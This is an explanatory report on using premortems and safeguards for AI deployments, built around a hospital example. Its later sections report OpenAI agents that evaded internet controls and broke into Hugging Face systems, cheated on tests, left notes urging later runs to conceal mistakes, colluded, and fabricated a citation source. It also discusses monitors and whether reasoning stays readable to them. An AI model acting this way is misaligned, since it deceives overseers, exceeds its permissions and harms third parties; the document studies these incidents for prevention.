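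The Treasury's scenarios describe the result of an attack but not the mistakes that led to it, so they would be less useful for prevention than the Belfer Center premortem. Carpenter and colleagues answer that thinking about catastrophes every year leads people to consider countermeasures. Making developers pay would be a stronger incentive. Trout (2024) proposed that a government agency estimate the harm from various AI disasters and that developers pay a fee for each large training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, but a fee based on that alone would not reward a developer for better safeguards.

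### What the stories have changed

Alignment stories have had their clearest influence on research. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a 2022 overview, links to Christiano's story, and Sienicki and Sienicki draw on that overview in turn. Safeguards that exist because of a published story are much harder to find. Companies use imagined failures in their safety frameworks, but they write their own threat models. In 2024, Karnofsky published a paper on "if-then commitments", in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. The paper can't have prompted Anthropic's first framework, which came out the year before. The Belfer premortem is less than two months old, so it is too early to expect much from it.

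So far, laws have influenced failure stories rather than the reverse, since the Harvard team took its definition of a major event from existing laws. Politicians do pay attention to imagined disasters. In August 2026 the House Intelligence Committee warned of "Black Swan" AI risks in a review of the official report on the September 11 attacks. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) objects that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from the growing threat of extremist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, had already warned of the dangers of using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI.

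These are good reasons not to treat a story as a forecast, but they are weaker objections to using a story to help people look for mistakes. Terrorists have also used AI in real life. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that they had begun using it years ago.

No published AI story has obviously led to dedicated funding, but official scenarios in other fields have shaped what governments prepare for. The United States based a national list of emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios. Twelve concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. A government that adopts a set of AI scenarios should therefore decide in advance what would make it rewrite them.

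## Does a premortem earn the trust of the people affected?

Besides improving the plan, a premortem might make people trust the project more. At the hospital, nurses could raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Patients could see that someone had written down their fears and answered them, and a regulator could check each promised measure against the failure it is meant to prevent. Nobody seems to have measured trust before and after a premortem on an AI system, so the evidence comes from related exercises.

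Trust is warranted when people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies, so more trust is not always better. If nurses catch 60% of wrong doses but patients believe they catch nearly all, a reassuring leaflet does harm, because patients who trust their instructions won't call the ward when a dose looks odd.

### Staff

Klein argued in 2007 that people who spot a weakness in a premortem "feel valued for their intelligence and experience". McDermott remembers that it brought her group together. In an interview with the New York Fed, Klein said it isn't enough for leaders to tell staff to speak their minds, because staff know there can be repercussions and "you'd be an idiot to take that seriously". A leader who reads first and criticizes the plan is more convincing. But Klein's only examples of a lasting effect on an organisation's culture came from his own companies. He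 hoped premortems helped others too, but said he couldn't claim that they did.

Klein also said he had never seen a premortem fail. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reports more trouble with a similar exercise. Between 2019 and 2025, facilitators ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people at Google. Each team read a story about the future of its own technology, played the parts of users, regulators and others, and then set itself objectives. Although the teams had volunteered, the researchers identified 24 ways the workshops went wrong.

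In one workshop, a senior manager spoke early to justify decisions the team had already made. He then posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone, and the junior members said very little. The facilitators asked people to write before speaking and invited the junior members by name. By the afternoon, junior engineers were challenging the manager's earlier points. A leader who speaks first builds trust only by criticizing the plan. Calling on quiet people doesn't always help, since in other workshops it produced only reluctant, minimal answers.

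One session may also do little to change people's habits. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* covers ways to help health workers speak up, and includes two studies of workshops in which anaesthetists practised on simulated cases. The anaesthetists spoke up more in one study, but there was no significant change in the other.

What managers do after the session may matter more. Lange and colleagues saw signs of continued attention when teams wrote their objectives into their project plans, but typically saw few such signs after workshops that ended in general discussion. These are the facilitators' own observations, and they did not formally measure outcomes. Still, a nurse would understandably stop speaking up if she said in a premortem that she had too many drafts to check and then got more the following month.

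### Patients and other affected people

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 16 organisations whose guidance gives public understanding and trust as a reason to involve affected people. One of them, the research institute Data & Society, says "people trust processes they understand and influence". This is plausible, but it is advice, not a measurement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people trust AI more when they think it is fair and gives users some control. That fits the advice, though an organisation can make a system seem fairer without making it fairer.

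At Google, the engineers played the affected people. This can improve a plan, but it gives the real people no influence over it, and so no new reason to trust it. *Reality Check* (2025) describes a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, whose first step is to identify the groups a system is most likely to harm. For the hospital, these might be patients who live alone, take many medicines or read little English. One patient might say she can't read the strength on a box of tablets without her glasses. The hospital could print the strength in large type on her instructions, or admit that it has no answer. If it wrote down her concern and did nothing, she might trust it less than if it had never asked.

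Most patients won't take part in the premortem, so the hospital also has to decide whether to show them its failure stories. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to detailed warnings about chatbots that give health information. All 500 participants, who were US adults, saw the same five conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read a series of cards, each with a risk and an example of a bad answer.

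People who read the cards rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for the others. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. These results give some support to a company that expects failure stories to alarm its customers.

But the fall in trust may have been justified. Among people who saw only the usual line, trust was highest in those who understood AI least, and the cards narrowed this gap. More disappointingly, the cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Participants who knew more about AI did become more confident, but those who least enjoyed analytical thinking became less confident.

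The cards described what could go wrong, but patients also need to know what to do about it. The hospital could end its story about the wrong dose with a phone number to call if the instructions differ from what the patient took on the ward. A review of 127 papers, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people how to respond.

Honesty can also make people trust the person who gives the warning, even if they like the product less. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that, in experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, openness about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines "decreases acceptance but increases trust". This doesn't contradict the chatbot experiment, because Zhou and colleagues measured trust in the chatbots, not in whoever wrote the cards.

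*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey about an AI system that might have painful experiences. Among the public, 48% of those told that safeguards against this were in place favoured the system, compared with 21% of those told there were none and 42% of those told nothing about safeguards. People seem to assume that safeguards exist unless told otherwise. A company therefore gains little support by announcing a safeguard but loses a lot by admitting that it has none, which gives it a reason to announce safeguards that barely work. The respondents had no evidence that the safeguards they read about worked. The survey measured support rather than trust, but a hospital's patients could be just as easy to reassure.

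### Regulators and clients

Regulators need to be able to check a project more than they need to trust it. An inspector who has read the story about the out-of-date medication list can ask whether the nurse who reads every draft sees the same wrong dose on the screen, and whether the hospital has built the block it promised. Without the story, she might accept the nurse's review as an adequate safeguard. A premortem could make inspections much better in this way, but there is no direct evidence yet that it does.

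Clients' trust seems to come mostly from control and results. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports interviews with researchers who build AI systems for partner organisations. One researcher described a partner that wanted more control at first because it didn't know what the system would do. Once the partner had used the system and trusted its output, it no longer needed the complicated interface. The researcher thought the partner would never have deployed the system without that early control. The same researcher found that one success with a wildlife conservation group made it easier to win the trust of others.

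A premortem takes place before there are any results, but it can give a client some control. For example, the client could help choose the warning signs and decide what happens when one appears.

### Premortems for show

Critics call safety work "safety-washing" when an organisation does it for appearances. A premortem can easily become safety-washing because it is quick, looks candid and doesn't commit anyone to act. If the hospital told patients that it would phone everyone on high-risk drugs the day after they went home, but never paid anyone to make the calls, patients would feel safer even though their risk hadn't changed.

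Klein, who invented the premortem, has complained about its misuse too. In 2019 he and two former investors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, which *Problems with Premortems* cites as an unpublished manuscript. The host of *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast episode with all three, calls the paper a detailed look at how to conduct a premortem properly. Misuse can come from haste or misunderstanding as well as from a wish to impress people. An outsider will find it hard to tell which, since either way the premortem produces a list of failures and no better plan.

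Lange and colleagues warn that workshops like theirs can turn into "compliance or reputation rituals". One reason is that facilitators try to win engineers' trust by presenting ethics as good for the product, which may make it harder to argue later that the product itself is a mistake.

Some arithmetic shows how little an outsider learns from the bare fact that a premortem took place. Suppose that half of all hospitals are careful, with nurses who catch 90% of errors, and half are careless, with nurses who catch 60%. Suppose also that 90% of the careful hospitals hold a premortem, and so do 70% of the careless ones. Someone who hears that a hospital has held one should then think:

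P(careful, given a premortem) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

This is barely more than the 50% she started with. Now suppose she hears instead that the hospital has passed its monthly test with planted errors. Careful hospitals pass about 96% of the time and careless ones about 5%:

P(careful, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

The test result is far better evidence, provided that someone independent makes sure the planted errors are not too easy to find. The premortem was still somewhat useful, because the hospital learned from it that the test was needed.

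### Reasons for secrecy

Lawyers may advise against writing failure stories down. In a US lawsuit, an injured patient's lawyers can usually demand relevant internal documents, and a story that predicted her injury would be hard to explain to a jury. But the most damaging record would show that the hospital predicted a failure and did nothing about it, while a record of the block and its tests would help the hospital's defence. An organisation that skips premortems to avoid creating such records will probably have more injured patients.

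Legislators can reduce the conflict by protecting safety discussions. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps many of a hospital's safety analyses out of court if the hospital prepares them for a registered patient safety organisation. This protection may help staff speak freely, but the law also makes the analyses confidential, so patients usually can't read them. The hospital can still tell patients separately which failures it is guarding against and how.

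Publishing some failure stories could help attackers. Few attackers would learn anything useful from a story about a tired nurse or an old medication list, but a detailed account of how someone tricked a model's filters and built a weapon could serve as instructions. A developer can describe that failure in general terms, publish its safety measures and test results, and withhold the steps. If it can fix the weakness, it can publish more afterwards.

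Outsiders can't check what a developer withholds from a premortem, so someone independent needs to read the full version. Anthropic's policy requires this in some cases. That reviewer should also judge whether each omission is necessary, because a developer may be tempted to withhold an embarrassing story by calling it dangerous.

### When the trust is deserved

Affected people should take part while the plan can still change, and keep a role after launch. The closest form of participation that *Reality Check* describes has them help set up a system's governance and inform its monitoring. The hospital could put two patients on the group that reviews the monthly test.

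Someone must also be able to stop the release, and it should be someone whose career doesn't depend on the project. At the hospital, the head of pharmacy could refuse to launch until the block works. Patients could fairly ask whether she has ever used that power.

The hospital should then report in public on each measure it has promised, including those that are late. After three months, its web page might look like this:

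| What could happen to you | What we promised | How it is going |
|---|---|---|
| Your instructions show an old dose | The software can't write them until a pharmacist has cleared your medication list | Working on both wards |
| A nurse misses a mistake | We test nurses with 20 planted errors a month, and give them fewer drafts if they catch fewer than 16 | They caught 18 in March, 17 in April and 14 in May. Each nurse now has fewer drafts, and caught errors rose to 17 in a repeat test |
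| You take the wrong tablets at home | We phone patients on high-risk drugs the next day | Late. We have filled one of two posts, so we reach only about half of you |

The last row will reduce some patients' trust that the hospital will call them, as it should, because patients who know that the hospital might not call can call the ward themselves.

Finally, the hospital should compare its failure stories with what later goes wrong. If an incident matches a story and the promised measure was in place, the measure needs work. If the measure was never funded, managers have to explain why. If no story came close, the team missed something, and patients can use the share of such incidents to judge how far to rely on its next list. The comparison works only if the hospital hears about its mistakes, and nurses on a ward with no reported incidents may be afraid to report them. The hospital could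 check by phoning a random sample of patients each month and comparing the dose they are taking with the one their doctor prescribed.

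## Why do new kinds of failure escape prediction?

A team's failure stories may miss an incident because the team was careless, but a careful team would miss some incidents too. In the torpedo experiment, premortem teams found more of the rare risks than brainstorming teams did, but engineers elsewhere could already have seen similar problems, and a failure that nobody has seen is much harder to foresee.

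### Familiar failures and convincing details

When people imagine what could go wrong, they first think of what has gone wrong before, especially if it was recent or dramatic. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. At the hospital, everyone has read about chatbots that make things up, so someone is sure to suggest that the model will invent a medicine. Nobody remembers an approval that was right at nine and wrong by noon, so that failure is less likely to come up. Relying on remembered examples is sensible for everyday risks, since familiar failures are often the most common, but it doesn't help people predict a failure they have no examples of.

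Detail causes a different problem. It makes a failure story more useful, but every extra detail that has to be true makes the story less likely. If a story has five steps, and each has a 0.7 chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole story is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Each step is more likely than not, so the story sounds plausible throughout, but five times out of six it won't come true. People tend to rate a detailed event as more likely than a broader one that includes it, a mistake that Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named the "conjunction fallacy". "A patient takes a double dose because a clerk typed in an old prescription" cannot be more likely than "a patient takes a double dose", but it is easier to picture.

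New kinds of failure are at a disadvantage in a premortem because a team can't supply the details of something it has never seen. "Two parts of the system will interact in a way we haven't considered" sounds like an excuse for having no answer, but it may well be more likely than any specific failure the team has listed. If someone does describe an unprecedented failure in detail, colleagues can always find a weak step and dismiss the rest.

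Official lists of risks can have a similar bias. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Nobody can confidently estimate the likelihood of a kind of AI failure that has never happened.

### Simple parts in unexpected combinations

Some failures are hard to imagine because every component works as intended. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes several such failures in a personal assistant built on language models, which collects notes, writes digests and sends messages to its owner. In one case, the assistant finished a task and recorded this in a file. The software happened to reserve that filename for control signals, and any text in the file caused the model to reply with a standard acknowledgement when nothing needed attention.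 Another component deleted those acknowledgements from outgoing messages because people had no use for them. As a result, the owner got no answers for 13 hours.

Wu concludes that none of the failing parts was complex and that the failure came from how they combined. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, which makes about 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A team could test every job, but it could not write a failure story for every pair, and nearly all of those stories would be dull and untrue.

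A language model also makes it harder to notice that a combination has failed. In another of Wu's incidents, a faulty character in some text caused a request to fail, and a second model received the error messages in place of a summary of the owner's notes. That model turned them into a confident article about a crisis that never happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the assistant delivered the article as ordinary news. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". An older program would probably have crashed or printed gibberish. At the hospital, the prescribing system might return an error message instead of a dose, and the model might turn it into a fluent sentence telling the patient to carry on as before.

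### Abilities that nobody planned

A hospital's printer will do the same things next year, but a new version of its AI model may be able to do things nobody asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one such ability. OpenAI had trained models to divide a task among several agents, which exchanged messages about it. Other agents, which had separate tasks and no such feature, then began leaving messages for one another in shared systems. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from the earlier training.

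The agents could do far more by pooling what they found than any of them could alone. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore find it safely below a danger threshold and wrongly assume that a hundred agents working together would be too. In a premortem on the training plan, participants would have had to identify a useful feature, helping agents work together, as the source of a problem in places where the developer had switched it off.

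Some surprises also come from users. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that however much a developer tests a model, "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise only once the model is put to the full range of real use.

### Estimating what a team has missed

A team can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to roughly estimate how many failure modes it has missed. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and count the marked fish in it.

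On a project, two groups work separately and compare their lists. Suppose that one group lists 20 failure modes and the other lists 15, and that 10 appear on both lists. The second group found 10 of the first group's 20, which is half. If it also found half of all the failure modes there are, its 15 must be half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them, the groups listed 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different failure modes, so about 5 remain unlisted.

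The estimate is too low when both groups think alike. It is based on the assumption that a failure mode on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, but some failure modes are so obvious that everyone lists them. If 8 of the 10 shared ones are this obvious, then the first group listed 12 less obvious ones and the second listed 7, with 2 in common. The estimate for the less obvious ones is 12 × 7 / 2 = 42, and adding the 8 obvious ones makes 50 in all. The estimated number of missing failure modes therefore rises from 5 to 25. Colleagues who trained together, or who began with suggestions from the same AI model, are especially likely to produce lists that overlap for this reason.

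The estimate can also be too high. If nurses look only at the ward and engineers only at the software, their lists will share few items even if together they have found nearly everything. The estimate also depends on whether "wrong dose" and "old dose copied from the list" are counted as the same failure mode. With lists this short, one such decision could reduce the number of shared items from 10 to 9 and raise the estimated total from 30 to 33.

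The method is most useful for warning that lists are incomplete. If two independent groups' lists overlap very little, the groups have probably left a lot out. But a large overlap doesn't show that the lists are complete, because a failure that neither group could conceive of can't appear on either list or affect the estimate. In 2018, two groups reviewing a face recognition system could have written identical lists. The formula would have given an estimate of zero missing failures, even though neither list would have included widespread mask-wearing during a pandemic.

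### An audit of checks that had missed

Wu's assistant provides some rare figures on how well a system's defences anticipate new failures. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 runtime checks. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, it still had 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. These lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu reviewed the first 15 to see whether the runtime checks in place before each incident could have caught it, and whether the checks added afterwards would prevent a repeat.

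| Result of the audit | Incidents (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 (13%) |
| The checks missed it because nobody had thought of that kind of problem | 12 (80%) |
| New checks do at least half the job of blocking a recurrence | 13 (87%) |

The zero is largely a result of how Wu chose the incidents. If a check had stopped a failure, there would have been no incident to study, so the checks could have stopped many other failures and still scored zero here. The 80% is more informative because it suggests that slightly stronger checks, or more checks of the same kinds, would not have caught most of these failures.

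The study covers one system on one computer. Wu and an AI model, Claude, ran the system, classified its failures and wrote the paper, and nobody else checked the classification. The audit also tested automatic checks, not premortems. Such checks look only for problems somebody has already described, while people in a premortem can at least wonder about new ones.

One exercise in the study came closer to a premortem. Wu tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected weak points. The six led to new safeguards, and the system then caught all 16. The exercise revealed gaps before they caused an incident, but only in places someone already suspected.

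A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing, for example, that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Noticing such a problem doesn't require a theory of what might go wrong. The share may be lower elsewhere, because Wu was an unusually attentive user.

The 87% is a good reason to learn from each incident, provided the lesson leads to more than a single repair. Wu fixed one programming error in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same error in eight others. The failures for which Wu added automatic scans of the whole system had not recurred by the end of the study.

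### OpenAI's incidents as a test of earlier threat models

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In September the company began to publish accounts of such behaviour, under rules set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 disclosed incidents by mid-October. These incidents are another test of foresight, because researchers had published threat models for AI agents well before 2026.

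Two of those earlier sources are especially useful for comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI added two kinds of behaviour to its framework for severe risks: undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Later that year, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* listed seven general conditions that could defeat safety techniques, including collusion between AI systems, early deception and sudden jumps in ability.

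| What agents did in 2026 | Had anyone described this kind of failure? | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated on tasks, for example by searching for the answers | Yes, at least ten years earlier | They broke into another company's systems to do it |
| Left notes telling later runs to conceal mistakes | Yes, as deception | The notes passed the behaviour on to later work |
| Cooperated although they had separate tasks | Yes, as collusion | They divided up the work and adopted one another's goals |
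| Invented data or a citation | Yes, the best-known failing of language models | One model uploaded a file so that it would have something to cite |

Earlier threat models had therefore described nearly all of these behaviours in broad terms. Not everyone was surprised. A post on the blog thezvi discusses another OpenAI case, in which models got round restrictions to finish a task, and calls this behaviour "the most classic alignment failure of all".

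But broad terms make prediction look easy. "Collusion" would also have covered two chatbots fixing the price of flights. A stricter test of a prediction is whether it led anyone to put the right safeguard in the right place. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. That may overstate what the monitors could have done at the time, since the company has improved them using what it learned from the incident. Even so, the failure to run monitors on those tests contributed at least as much to the break-in as the failure to imagine it.

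In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. In premortem terms, the company had a warning sign but no agreed response to it.

The agents' reasons would have been much harder to predict. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A team might have anticipated this much by asking what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task. But most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating. They carried on attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, because they had read that the marking would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the marking made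 no such check, so the agents gained nothing, and few people writing a failure story would have imagined that motive.

The published cases are not a fair sample of what went wrong. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that the reporting is voluntary, so OpenAI can keep cases to itself. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) indicates how much activity lies behind the 19 reports. Most of the 19 date from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. People also tend to find the failures they look for, such as cheating when a monitor is designed to catch it, so a list of detected incidents probably exaggerates how much the old threat models covered.

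Anthropic has this problem as well as OpenAI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from the documents that Anthropic publishes about its models and leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### Measures that work whatever the cause

After describing its response, OpenAI adds that "Future incidents may not resemble this one". A supporter of premortems can agree but reply that nobody needs to name every cause. A fire door works whether the fire began in a toaster or a fuse box, and an AI project can likewise choose measures that help against many failures, including some nobody has thought of.

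**Staged release** limits how many people an unforeseen failure can hurt. A trial is a good way to discover common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones. The hospital's trial covers 40 discharges a day, or 3,600 in 90 days. If no unforeseen failure seriously harms any of those patients, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 3,600, or 1 in 1,200, because at that rate it would have only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Across the hospital's 146,000 discharges a year, a rate of 1 in 1,200 would mean serious harm to about 120 patients.

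**Limited permissions** reduce the harm a failure can cause. The hospital's model can read the medication list but should not be able to change a prescription or send instructions to a patient on its own. This protection weakens as models become better at evading restrictions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models, and now monitors all internal use of models with tools.

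Monitoring can look for bad results instead of particular causes. Sheahan had language models search ChatGPT conversations for people who were becoming frustrated or upset, then determine whether the assistant had caused this. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the assistant had responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet command that deleted whole rows. Nobody had to predict that failure for monitoring to find it, but it was found only after the person had lost the data. The method also depends largely on people reacting, and a patient who takes the wrong dose of a medicine may not react until symptoms appear.

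**A way to halt the system** has to work when it is needed. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, and that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Such mechanisms need testing, because a broken one can appear to work. Wu found that 67 of the assistant's checks had contained no working code for months and had reported success every time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately causing a fault and seeing a check fail to respond.

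**Reserves for recovery** are what people need to carry on without the system and repair the harm. The hospital needs enough nurses on each shift who can still write instructions by hand, and a record of what every patient took home. It could test these reserves and its off switch together by turning the assistant off one ordinary morning.

Failure stories are still useful even if they never come true. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. A government that imagines this can work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal power it would need to have the computers shut down. The answers would be just as useful if a thief copied the model instead.

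Their pilot ratings also hint that general measures are rarely decisive. Mobilizing institutions helps in many of their scenarios but would decisively change the outcome in just 4% of them. Containing an AI system's deployment had the highest share, at 32%. The ratings are only illustrative, but the pattern is believable. Measures that help with almost everything may often only buy time for people to find the specific remedy.

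### When safeguards fail together

General measures can share a weakness, just as two nurses can make the same mistake if they read the same screen. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail on the same occasions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai use this example to introduce a comparison of seven techniques for making AI models behave safely. For each technique, they consider which of seven general failure modes might defeat it.

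The three easiest techniques to adopt share almost all their failure modes. They train a model on feedback from people, from another AI model or from a weaker supervisor, and all start from the same standard way of building models. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but did something else in new situations. A developer that combined the three easiest techniques would have less protection than the number of safeguards suggests.

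Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument, not experiments, and other researchers might fill in the grid differently. It also leaves out monitoring, testing before release and rules about who may use a model, which Dung and Mai suggest are promising because they differ so much from the training techniques. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the hospital's general measures would fail together, but the hospital should still ask whether they could.

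Staged release, monitoring and the off switch all depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. If nobody hears about the wrong doses, the trial looks like a success, monitoring raises no alarm and no one orders a halt. Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand times. If half of each safeguard's failures happen because news of harm never reaches the hospital, all three fail together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

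The break-in at Hugging Face shows how this can happen. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get. The monitors were also missing, which left gaps in several layers of protection at once. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

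Many safeguards for advanced AI also rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. If reasoning continues to reveal less, these safeguards will all weaken at the same time.

Dung and Mai advise choosing safeguards with different weaknesses, even if some are less reliable. If the first safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails on exactly the same occasions leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, cuts the risk to 3%. The hospital could phone a random sample of patients, which is slow and misses most of them but doesn't rely on the medication list, the nurse's screen or anyone's willingness to report a mistake.

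Two safeguards can share a weakness that goes unnoticed for a long time. In Wu's longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days because the computer's security settings blocked it. The same settings blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which for weeks looked like a sign that nothing was wrong. A team can look for shared weaknesses with another short premortem, in which it assumes that every safeguard failed on the same day and asks what they had in common. At the hospital, the answer might be a network fault that cut off the prescribing system, the monitoring and the phones.
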